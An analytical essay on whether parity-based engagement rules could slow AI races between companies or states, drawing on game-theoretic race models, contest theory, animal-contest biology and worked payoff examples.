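# Do rules against competing with equally capable rivals slow an AI race?

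## Three kinds of rule for deciding when to compete

In an AI race, developers try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The competitors may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, above all the United States and China. Much of the writing on AI races concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it. The worry about racing is that developers will take time, money and staff away from safety work to move faster, and that an uncontrolled system would harm others as well as the developer that built it.

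One idea for slowing a race is that developers should compete only when they hold a clear advantage. Closely matched rivals would then hold back instead of spurring each other on. AI policy has no settled name for such a rule. "Conservative engagement threshold" is a fair description, but most of the relevant research uses other terms and comes from the economics of contests, the study of animal fights and the theory of arms races.

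### The gap, the threshold and the rules

The capability gap is the difference between two developers' ability to build advanced AI, or between their best systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines computing power, research progress and GDP into one measure of this gap, which ranges upward from zero ("perfect parity") with no limit. Real developers never match exactly, so parity here means a gap too small to make either side the likely winner. An engagement threshold is the smallest advantage over a rival, or the lowest strength of its own, at which an actor chooses to compete. The threshold is conservative if it lies above the point where competing becomes worthwhile.

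Under a parity rule, a developer does not compete when a rival is equally capable. Deterrence by superiority means holding a lead so large that rivals decide not to compete. A threshold policy commits a developer to slow down, stop or add safeguards once capability, risk or a lead reaches a stated level. Several AI companies have published such policies.

These rules can conflict. A developer that wants to deter rivals by superiority has to race until it has the lead, which a parity rule forbids. The lead also has to last, because a rival that expects only a temporary head start has less reason to give up. RAND, a US research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that turns into self-reinforcing dominance, as opposed to a temporary head start. A threshold policy may not depend on rivals at all, if the stated level concerns only what the developer's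 own systems can do.

It also matters which behaviour a rule is meant to change. A developer decides whether to enter a contest, such as training a frontier system, how fast to go, and how much to spend on safety. A rule can change one of these decisions without changing the others. For example, a company might stay in the race at full speed and double its safety budget, or skip one generation of models and put the computing power it saved into the next.

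### A worked example

Suppose the winner of a contest takes a prize worth 1 and each competitor pays 0.35 to take part, win or lose. Let d be a developer's capability gap over its rival, negative if it is behind. If both compete, its chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The chance p is one half at d = 0 and approaches 1 as the lead grows. Competing is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.35, which happens from d = −0.62 upwards. A self-interested developer therefore competes at parity, where its expected gain is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, and also when it is somewhat behind.

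Under a conservative rule, a developer competes only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of winning, which requires a lead of d = 1.10. If both developers follow the rule, neither competes when the gap is between −1.10 and 1.10. But a developer that competes while its rival stands aside is certain to win and gets 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, whereas it would get nothing by standing aside too. The rule is therefore not self-enforcing, and the temptation for both developers to break it at once is strongest when they are equally capable.

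Under deterrence by superiority, by contrast, a self-interested rival in the same example gives up once it trails by more than 0.62, so a leader further ahead than that faces no competition. This threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the prize rises to 10 and the cost stays at 0.35, the rival competes until its chance of winning drops to 3.5 per cent, which takes a lead of 3.32. The threshold also depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues use the same curve but divide the gap by a number for technological uncertainty. When that number is 0.1, a lead of 0.062 has the same effect as a lead of 0.62 without the division.

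The conservative rule can also undo deterrence. A leader with d = 0.8 has a 69 per cent chance of winning, so the rule requires it to stand down. Its rival, with a 31 per cent chance, would have stayed out of a contest against it. But once the rival knows the leader has stood down, it can compete alone and gain 0.65.

### What standing down means in different games

Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the example at parity, it is an equilibrium for both developers to compete, but not for both to stand down. Both also do better when they both compete (0.15 each) than when they both stand down (nothing each), which makes the example close to a game called Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a round-by-round game of that type and shows how an accumulating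 risk of disaster turns it into a dilemma. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent, two players who always develop safely do better in total than two who never do.

The worked example changes in the same way when competing harms both sides. The table shows one developer's expected payoff at parity for different amounts of that harm.

| Expected harm to each side if anyone competes | Compete alone | Both stand down | Both compete | Stand down while the rival competes | Game |
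|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | Close to Deadlock |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.8 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.8 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1, and a further 0.4 if both compete | 0.55 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.1 | Chicken |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither competes than if both do. A side that stands down therefore gives its rival an advantage, and both sides will follow a parity rule only if something outside the game (a treaty with penalties, a regulator, the prospect of later retaliation) changes the payoffs.

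A stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both developers compete and a better one where neither does. A developer will stand down without being forced to if it is confident that its rival will too.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and the worst outcome for each is that neither yields. If neither side randomizes, then in equilibrium one competes and the other yields, so the players need a way to determine who yields. A visible capability gap could determine this, with the weaker side yielding, but equally capable rivals have no such cue.

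One race may contain several of these games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theoretic benchmark of AI safety scenarios, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### The dispute over which game AI is

The popular view is that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this conclusion by defining each side's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so pausing alone always makes a side less secure. This definition leaves out any catastrophe that would hit both sides, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that omission.

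*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes the risk of catastrophe in its model. Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk. One country builds AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

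Accelerating against a slow rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt, which the RAND report calls a coordination game. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the game changes from one type to the other at c = 2. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues still expect incentives to favour acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms based on a common understanding of the risks.

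They regard chicken as "generally unrealistic for AGI", but this depends on an assumption they list among the model's limitations, that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a two-sided race adds enough danger of its own, the game becomes chicken again, as in the last row of the table. In a repeated version of the model, countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. The threat of permanent acceleration can then keep both at the baseline pace if joint restraint brings higher returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. The threat does not work if neither country can detect that the other has sped up.

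A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but here each side is tempted to sabotage the other. In equilibrium both do, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse in the model, so repetition does not always help. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

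The opposing case goes back at least to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls superintelligence a "trust dilemma", its term for a stag hunt. A philosophy teacher makes the case most bluntly in an August 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. The post is a reply to, among others, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence looked extremely unstable because breaking out would be so easy and rewarding.

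In the post's model, nobody gains or loses anything if nobody builds superintelligence. Whoever builds it first wins W with probability 1 − q, and with probability q the result is doom, a loss of D for everyone. A developer whose rival has paused gains from building only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, so the game turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt at q = W/(W + D). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, this happens at a 10 per cent chance of doom; if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a developer whose rival has paused cannot lose to that rival.

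The fear of losing does not change which game the developers are playing, but it does mean that less suspicion is enough to upset the good equilibrium. Set W = 1, D = 9 and q = 0.2, which makes the game a stag hunt. If losing to an aligned rival is worth −1, a developer does better to build once it thinks the rival is more than 56 per cent likely to build. If losing is worth −5, the threshold falls to 29 per cent. Aschenbrenner's worry is therefore still a reason why assurance would have to be very good.

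*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the basic premise of the stag hunt reading. In its model, one side's waiting does nothing to lower the odds of disaster, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. The table shows the same effect on a small scale. If the rival is going to compete anyway, competing too is better by 0.15 whether the shared harm is 0.4 or 0.8. Much of the disagreement is about whether holding back makes disaster less likely or someone else builds the system regardless. Two-player models in which a joint pause stops all development assume that holding back helps, which would not be true if a third developer kept going.

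The label may also depend on the capability gap. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each pause or race, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and find that the temptation to race is strongest near parity. In a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty (0.1) and perfect parity, their formulas imply that both states race if losing control of the system is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it pauses regardless of its rival from about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until 3.6. A parity rule would thus constrain states most when they are most tempted to break it, and outside parity the state that is behind needs a rule most. The paper is a preprint, and its numbers mainly illustrate a mechanism.

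A few writers reject the premise that racing benefits the developer doing it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing underestimate the risks and overestimate the private benefits. If they are right, competing starts to benefit a developer only well above parity, and a developer that stands down at parity is following its own interest. The rule would then be advice, and the difficulty would be persuading people to believe it.

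Nearly all of this reasoning assumes public information, meaning that both sides know both capabilities. Under private information, each side knows only its own. Abraham and colleagues assume that everyone knows the payoffs, risks and probabilities, and leave private information to later work; Roussel and colleagues treat the gap as known. Without that knowledge, a parity rule can fail even among developers that obey it. If two exactly matched companies each believe they lead by 1.2, both will conclude that they have cleared the 1.10 threshold and will compete. If each instead believes it trails by 0.7, both will stay out even without a rule. A developer that cannot estimate the gap can still set a threshold on its own strength, and contest theory mostly studies the problem in that form.

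## Contest theory and its tests in animals

Biologists have analysed the choice between fighting and giving way since the 1970s, mostly with a game called hawk–dove. Two animals want the same resource. A hawk fights until it wins or is seriously injured. A dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. If the resource helps an animal more than an injury harms it, hawks take over the population. If the injury does more harm than the resource does good, the game has the same payoff structure as chicken, and the population settles at a mixture of hawks and doves.

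In the basic game, all animals are equally strong. Real contestants differ in strength, and usually know their own strength better than their opponent's. Adding strength that opponents can't see to the game shows when a rule like "escalate only if you are strong enough" can survive among self-interested players.

### A threshold on one's own strength

In one model of a contest, two sides each have a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each knows only its own. They decide at the same time whether to escalate. If both do, they fight, and the stronger side wins a prize worth V while the loser suffers a loss of C. If only one escalates, it takes the prize without a fight. If neither does, they split the prize.

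Suppose the rival escalates only when its strength is above some threshold t, and consider a side whose own strength is exactly t. If it escalates, it meets a weaker rival with probability t and collects V, and it meets a stronger one with probability 1 − t and pays C. If it holds back, it gets V/2 from a weaker rival and nothing from a stronger one. The threshold is an equilibrium when the two options are worth the same:

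tV − (1 − t)C = tV/2, so t = 2C/(2C + V).

Sides above the threshold t do better by escalating, because they would win some of their fights. When the prize equals the cost of losing, t is 2/3 and one meeting in nine is a fight. When the prize is four times that cost, t drops to 1/3 and four meetings in nine are fights.

| Prize | Threshold t | Neither escalates | One escalates alone | Fight | Fight, if the two are equally strong |
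|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = C | 0.67 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 33% |
| V = 4C | 0.33 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 67% |
| V = 10C | 0.17 | 3% | 28% | 69% | 83% |

A threshold rule can survive even when neither side can see the other's strength. But each side's choice depends only on its own strength, so the rule doesn't specifically restrain close rivals. Equally strong sides always make the same choice, fighting if they are strong and leaving each other alone if they are weak, which is why they fight more often than the average pair.

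In the model, the two sides also would not keep to a threshold higher than self-interest requires. Suppose V = C = 1 and both sides promise to escalate only above 0.8. Fights fall from 11 to 4 per cent of meetings, and the average payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.48. But every side below 0.8, even the weakest, now expects 0.6 from escalating and 0.4 from keeping its promise. As in the earlier example with visible gaps, something outside the game would have to enforce the higher threshold.

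At the equilibrium threshold, a weak side does exactly as well by escalating as by holding back, because it loses every fight whether its strength is 0.1 or 0.6. Bluffing stays in check because, if more weak sides escalated, they would run into each other and into strong sides too often for it to be worthwhile.

The result also depends on what the two sides receive when neither escalates. If they lose the prize, the threshold falls to C/(C + V), and with V = C one meeting in four is a fight. An arrangement for sharing the prize would make restraint more attractive even before any enforcement.

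If each side could see the other's strength, this model would have no fights, because the weaker side would always yield. There would be no sharing either, because a side with even the smallest lead would escalate and take everything. That is an artefact of assuming that the stronger side always wins, but it means that transparency and mutual restraint can conflict. *The Hawk–Dove game revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, 1994) analysed thresholds for fighting ability that varies continuously across a population.

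### Assessing a rival

Most animals can learn something about an opponent before committing to a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The logic of asymmetric contests*, worked out how a difference visible to both sides may settle a contest without one. The difference can be unrelated to strength, such as which animal arrived first, provided both sides treat it as decisive.

Ownership often settles contests between well-matched animals. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams, American Scientist, 1998) lists baboons, butterflies, lions and red deer among the species whose owners usually keep a disputed resource with little serious fighting. In Mesterton-Gibbons's model of such contests, however, this convention fails when animals are unlikely to live long enough to find another site, because it is then better to fight for the present one. A developer that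 regards AGI as the last prize worth winning is in a similar position, so an agreed cue about who goes first would do little to restrain it.

When no cue shows which animal is stronger, the two can find out by fighting a little. *Evolution of fighting behaviour* (Enquist and Leimar, 1983) treats a contest as a series of samples. Each bout gives both animals a noisy reading of their relative strength, and an animal leaves once its running estimate looks bad enough. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many bouts to detect. This model, called sequential assessment, therefore predicts the longest fights between nearly equal rivals. An engagement threshold based on the gap in strength is hardest to apply to such rivals, because finding out that they are equal takes the most fighting.

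Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, extended this to pairs of animals that meet repeatedly. One animal in each pair has a fixed but unknown chance of winning each fight, and both can update their beliefs after every result. In the simulations, the most successful strategies fought for a limited period and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. The length of this period depended on how harmful fighting was and on the difference in strength.

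A calculation with their payoffs shows why the losses from fighting matter. The resource is worth 1, and an animal starts by treating every probability of winning from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n straight defeats, its estimated chance of winning is 1/(n + 2). The animal looks only one round ahead, and its opponent keeps fighting. If a fight takes 0.2 from the winner and 0.6 from the loser, the animal needs at least a 43 per cent chance of winning to go on, so it quits after one defeat. If a fight takes 0.1 from the winner and 0.2 from the loser, it needs at least 18 per cent and quits after four defeats.

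Hall and colleagues found that when animals already know their relative strength, sharing is stable only if the two are similarly strong and fighting does little harm. In most other conditions, one animal dominates and the other submits. Of the results from animal models, this one comes closest to supporting a parity rule. However, it applies only when fights do little harm, whereas the case for restraint in AI rests on a contest being very harmful.

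Studies of a variety of species have confirmed the prediction that evenly matched rivals fight for longer, according to the American Scientist article, but damselflies were a puzzle. Marden and Waage staged territorial contests between males with different fat reserves, which fuel their aerial duels. The leaner male gave up in more than 90 per cent of cases, as if it had compared itself with its rival. Yet contests did not tend to be shorter when the difference in reserves was larger. A damselfly stores its fat internally, and reserves were not correlated with anything an opponent could see, such as body length or wingspan.

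Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Dugatkin then built a model in which each male knows only its own reserves and decides what share of them to use. If reserves vary enough across the population, there is a stable strategy in which every male is willing to use the same share, at least half of its reserves. The male with smaller reserves then always gives up first, even though neither male assesses its rival.

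Larger samples did not settle which account is right. If animals assess their rivals, contest length should depend on the difference between the two rivals' reserves, while the model without assessment predicts that it is related to the loser's final reserves. In pooled data on contests longer than 500 seconds, the difference explained 14 per cent of the variation in length and the loser's final reserves explained 29 per cent. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams call the results inconclusive because both measures leave most of the variation unexplained.

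Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The mismeasure of animal contests*, showed that the problem extends well beyond damselflies. A negative correlation between strength difference and contest length, which biologists had long read as a sign of mutual assessment, can appear even when each animal assesses only itself. Suppose strengths are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a contest's length is exactly proportional to the weaker animal's strength. The correlation between the gap and the length is then −0.5, because a large gap usually means a weak loser, and weak losers quit early. The gap therefore seems to explain 25 per cent of the variation, more than it explained among the damselflies.

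A better test separates the effect of the winner's strength from that of the loser's. For a loser of given strength, a stronger winner should shorten the contest if the animals assess each other, but not if each monitors only its own condition.

The finding removes the most obvious evidence for deterrence by superiority. A laggard that drops out may have recognised the leader's strength, or it may have run out of money. A larger or more visible lead would have made it drop out sooner only in the first case.

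### When overconfidence pays

So far the players have judged their own strength correctly. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, asked whether natural selection would keep their judgement accurate. Two individuals can claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it and loses nothing. If both do, each loses c and the stronger one gets the resource. If neither does, neither gets anything.

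Each individual overestimates or underestimates the other's strength by ε, with equal probability. It also adds a bias k to its estimate of its own strength, so it is overconfident if k is positive and underconfident if k is negative. It claims the resource whenever it believes it is stronger.

When r/c is greater than 3/2, the only equilibrium is a population in which everyone is overconfident by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is always possible, and an unbiased population is possible only if the errors are small. Below 1/3, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. If the errors are normally distributed, there is a single threshold at r/c of about 0.7, above which individuals are overconfident and below which they are underconfident. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at that threshold.

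A bold individual gains by taking resources that stronger but cautious rivals leave unclaimed, and by not giving up resources it would have won. Greater uncertainty about rivals makes the best bias larger, whether toward boldness or caution. The dividing line stays at 0.7 with three players, and falls to 0.45 if a contest harms winners only a fifth as much as losers.

The biased population earns less on average than an accurate one would. Suppose r = 2c, strengths are normally distributed, and ε is half a standard deviation of the gap in strength between rivals. Johnson and Fowler's formulas then imply fights in 34 per cent of meetings when everyone is overconfident and 10 per cent when nobody is biased. Average earnings are 0.66c and 0.81c respectively. However, a single overconfident individual in an accurate population would earn more than the accurate ones.

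The model applies to thresholds as well as beliefs, because an individual with accurate self-knowledge that claims whenever its estimated gap exceeds −k behaves exactly like one with bias k. Overconfidence is then equivalent to competing from slightly behind, and underconfidence to competing only with a clear lead. Selection favours waiting for a lead only when the prize is worth less than about 0.7 times the cost of fighting for it. However, the model's assumption that an unclaimed resource is wasted favours boldness. If restraint preserved the prize or let the two sides share it, the 0.7 figure would presumably be higher.

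That equivalence is also the main objection to the claim that false beliefs evolve. Individuals in the model must follow the rule "claim if you think you are stronger", which ignores how much the prize is worth. When the prize is large, this rule makes them claim too rarely, and overestimating their own strength corrects the error. A player who could weigh costs and benefits would get the same result with accurate beliefs by changing its decision rule. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) separate biases in belief from biases in outcome in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, and argue that explanations based on overestimating one's chances in conflict are still lacking in crucial respects.

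In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) accept that an accurate individual could manage its errors by acting cautiously or boldly as the stakes required. They compare this with designers setting a smoke alarm to go off too often because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. False beliefs can still evolve, they argue, because brains and evolution have limits. A built-in bias may use fewer resources, work faster, or be easier for selection to reach than a mind that calculates the odds each time. This is plausible for organisms, but a company with analysts and a board has less excuse for relying on such a bias. Companies still have an incentive to act boldly when the prize is large and rivals are hard to read, whether or not their beliefs are accurate.

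Johnson and Fowler leave out bluffing because players in their model can't see each other's confidence. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let bluffing and overconfidence evolve together among players linked in a network. They found that bluffing brings a clear but risky advantage, while overconfidence can harm the overconfident player.

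### Equal strength and unknown willingness

A player can know that its rival is equally strong without knowing whether it will compete. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models this case with two players who divide a territory and know they are equally strong. Each can challenge the status quo by claiming more, a step that combines arming and bargaining. Neither knows the other's cost of challenging, which may include troops, sanctions and a damaged reputation.

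The best challenge is the largest demand that the other side would rather accept than fight over. A lone challenger therefore gets what it demands, and conflict happens only when both sides challenge at once. Each side again follows a threshold strategy, challenging only if its own cost is low enough.

The effect of fear on the threshold depends on the type of game. A side that expects the other to challenge becomes more willing to challenge in a game of strategic complements, such as a stag hunt, and less willing in a game of strategic substitutes, such as chicken.

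Suppose, for illustration, that each player's hidden cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a challenge is worth 0.2 against a peaceful rival and 0.8 against a rival that is also challenging, because challenging avoids having to concede. If all players expected a peaceful rival, only the 20 per cent with costs below 0.2 would challenge. But a 20 per cent risk of facing a challenger raises the value of challenging to 0.32, so 32 per cent now challenge. That raises the value to 0.39, and the process continues until 50 per cent challenge. More than half of these challengers would have left a peaceful rival alone.

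With the two values swapped, fear discourages challenges rather than prompting them. Eighty per cent of players would challenge a rival they knew to be peaceful, and this falls to 50 per cent when the rival might also challenge. Conflict occurs in one meeting in four in both cases, but reassurance reduces it in the first case and encourages a challenge in the second.

According to Baliga and Sjöström, risk-averse players are in a game of complements if conflict does them little harm and moving first brings a large advantage; otherwise they are in a game of substitutes. Making conflict more harmful can also make it more frequent. When the harm is low, increasing it makes each side ready to concede more, which makes challenges more tempting. Further increases deter challenges only when the harm is already very high. In earlier work on games of complements, Baliga and Sjöström found that talks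 between the parties could restore trust, and that a hawkish third party could set off a spiral of fear by sending messages.

A parity rule faces both problems. Even if two developers could measure their capabilities precisely and found them equal, each would still have to guess how badly the other wanted to go ahead.

### Weapons that settle contests without a fight

A superior competitor can deter a rival only if the rival recognises that superiority and believes in it. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals achieve this with signals that are a burden to produce. A gazelle that has noticed a predator may leap high several times before it runs. Only a gazelle in excellent condition can spare the energy, so the predator does well to look for other prey. Many biologists first rejected the idea, but theorists later used formal models to show that it works if stronger signals impose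 a greater burden and the burden is heaviest for weak individuals.

Suppose an animal gains 1 when its display makes rivals yield, but loses 0.6 by displaying if it is strong and 1.4 if it is weak. Only strong animals will display, so rivals can trust the display. If those losses fall by half, to 0.3 and 0.7, every animal will display, and rivals can no longer use the display to judge strength.

The evolutionary biologist Doug Emlen, who wrote the book *Animal Weapons*, explains in VOA's *'Animal Weapons' Offer Lessons for Human Arms Race* that the largest male fiddler crabs in some populations carry a claw that weighs as much as the rest of the body. Males wave their claws and compare sizes, and the one with the smaller claw usually walks away. Because such displays settle most contests, the species with the most extreme weapons hardly ever fight. Emlen sees American aircraft carriers as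 deterrents of the same kind.

There is good evidence that such weapons burden the animals that bear them. Lane and McCullough (2025) cite studies of stunted growth in other body parts, impaired movement and higher energy use. They also point out that biologists have studied the burden of using weapons in combat much less, which is the burden a rival has to consider when deciding whether to fight.

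Signals that take less to produce can also deter rivals, at least for a time. Mantis shrimps defend their cavities in coral rubble by spreading a pair of claw-like appendages. They cannot fight just after moulting, yet Adams and Caldwell observed that they threaten more often then, and often drive off intruders that would easily beat them. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons built a model to explain this, in which a threat makes the animal more vulnerable if the intruder attacks anyway. In the model, the strongest residents threaten because they seldom face a stronger intruder, the weakest threaten because they have no other way of keeping their cavity, and those in between do not threaten.

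Intruders respect the threat because testing it is dangerous. Johnson and Fowler report that Maynard Smith and Parker argued more generally in 1976 that bluffing is more likely among animals that can seriously injure each other, since calling a bluff may be dangerous. The risk of injury can therefore deter challenges to a false claim of superiority as well as a true one.

The value of superiority also depends on the number of rivals. Emlen argues that extreme weapons evolve mainly in species that fight one-on-one, where the better-armed animal wins more reliably. Dung beetle species that duel, for example, tend to have large horns, while those that fight in a scramble do not.

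*Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels* (Fea, Boisseau and colleagues, 2020), which Emlen co-authored, tested the idea with the built-in computer players of the war game StarCraft 2. In each battle, one player had either units that were 20 per cent more durable or a higher skill setting, and it faced between one and six opponents. Both advantages helped most in duels, relative to an even share of victories, and helped less as the number of opponents grew. In battles with more than four contestants, the stronger players won less than an even share.

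Two further experiments by Fea and colleagues had similar results. Early spending on weapons technology predicted victory better in duels than in battles of four or eight. A program with advanced units also did best in duels, even though each opponent's forces were worth 50 per cent more by the game's own measure. Conversely, weakened programs seemed to suffer less in larger battles, but neither of the two trends was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.13).

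In the terms used for AI races, the experiment measured decisiveness, and found that a given lead is more decisive between two rivals than among several. It could not test deterrence, because the programs fought until only one was left and none could stay out. A leader might still deter a crowd of weaker rivals, but each of them would have better reason to compete than it would in a duel.

Emlen himself doubts that the lesson of the fiddler crab extends to the most powerful human weapons. He says in the VOA report that these are now widely available, and that if everyone has a bomb, rivals can no longer size each other up and know when to back down. The crab's claw works as a signal because most males cannot grow one that large. A weapon that strong and weak rivals can both get does not show which of them is stronger. Emlen also finds no parallel in the animal kingdom for weapons of mass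 destruction. Animals that misjudge each other can find out which is stronger in a short fight that both usually survive.

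## One-shot race models: what knowing a rival's capability does to safety

In the best-known models of AI races, developers can't hold a trial fight or retreat. Every developer competes and decides once how much safety to give up for speed. These models therefore can't show whether developers would keep to a rule about standing down, but they do show how safety changes when racing developers can see each other's capability.

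### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that several later papers extend. Each team's capability x is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its score is x − s. The team with the highest score always wins. Its system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

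A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival wins safely in its place. A team with η = 0 doesn't care which team wins safely, while a team with η = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities only go up to 0.5 but little if they go up to 10.

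Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality in 2013, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team gives up a small amount of safety ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. But the team already had a one-half chance of winning, and that win is now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2η). If this value exceeds 1, both teams choose full safety.

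Under private information, each team chooses s = x/(1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks.

Under public information, only the capability gap Δ between the two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the laggard has to set its safety Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − η)s. The leader picks the highest safety at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, which is s = Δ/η. If the teams are equally capable, s is zero and a disaster is certain.

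Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can make the race more dangerous. With η = 1 and μ = 4, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero when teams know nothing, 8 per cent under private information and 23 per cent under public information. Public information is riskier because the teams only have to be close in capability for them to take risks, and the probability of that falls slowly as μ grows. Under private information, a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls faster, with the square of μ.

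Either private or public information can be riskier, depending on the parameters. With η = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 per cent under private information and 42 per cent under public information. Only the no-information condition is always at least as safe as the other two.

### When a small lead may not be enough

In this race, the tiniest advantage in score settles the outcome. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that assumption with a race in which luck plays a part. Two states have capabilities x between 0 and μ as before, and a state's performance is k = x − s. State i wins against state j with probability

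Pr(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))),

where m is decisiveness. This is the curve from the worked example at the start, with the gap multiplied by m. If m = 1, a lead of 0.1 in performance wins 52.5 per cent of the time. If m = 10, the same lead wins 73.1 per cent of the time. As m grows without limit, the race turns into the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

Each state's expected payoff is

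sᵢ · Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) · sⱼ · Pr(j wins).

A state can gain 0.1 in performance by giving up 0.1 in safety. Against an equal rival, that adds 2.5 percentage points to its chance of winning when decisiveness (m) is 1, and 23 points when it is 10. Higher decisiveness therefore strengthens the incentive to give up safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues connect decisiveness with how well developers understand the path to the technology. It is low when developers are searching a wide space of ideas and high when they are improving something that already exists. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a given effort would help. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult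 to quantify and give no figure for AI.

The equilibrium again depends on what the states know. Let F(c) be the probability that a state's capability, plus a random term for luck in the race, is less than c. The luck term shrinks as m rises. In each case below, safety can't exceed 1.

- With no information, both states choose s = μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)]).
- Under private information, a state with capability x chooses s(x) = ∫F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η, where the integral runs over all values of c up to x. Safety rises with capability.
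- Under public information, there is no simple formula for the general case. If p is the leader's chance of winning, s₁ its safety and s₂ the laggard's, neither side can gain from a small change when m(1 − p)(s₁ − (1 − η)s₂) = 1 and mp(s₂ − (1 − η)s₁) = 1.

For two equally capable states under public information, these conditions reduce to s = 2/(mη).

The table shows the disaster risk these equations give when μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the values in Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration.

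| Decisiveness m | A lead of 0.1 wins | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 67% | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | 73% | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that public information is safer than private information when m is below 6, and less safe when m is above 6. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1, about a fifth of the average gap between two states, wins 65 per cent of the time.

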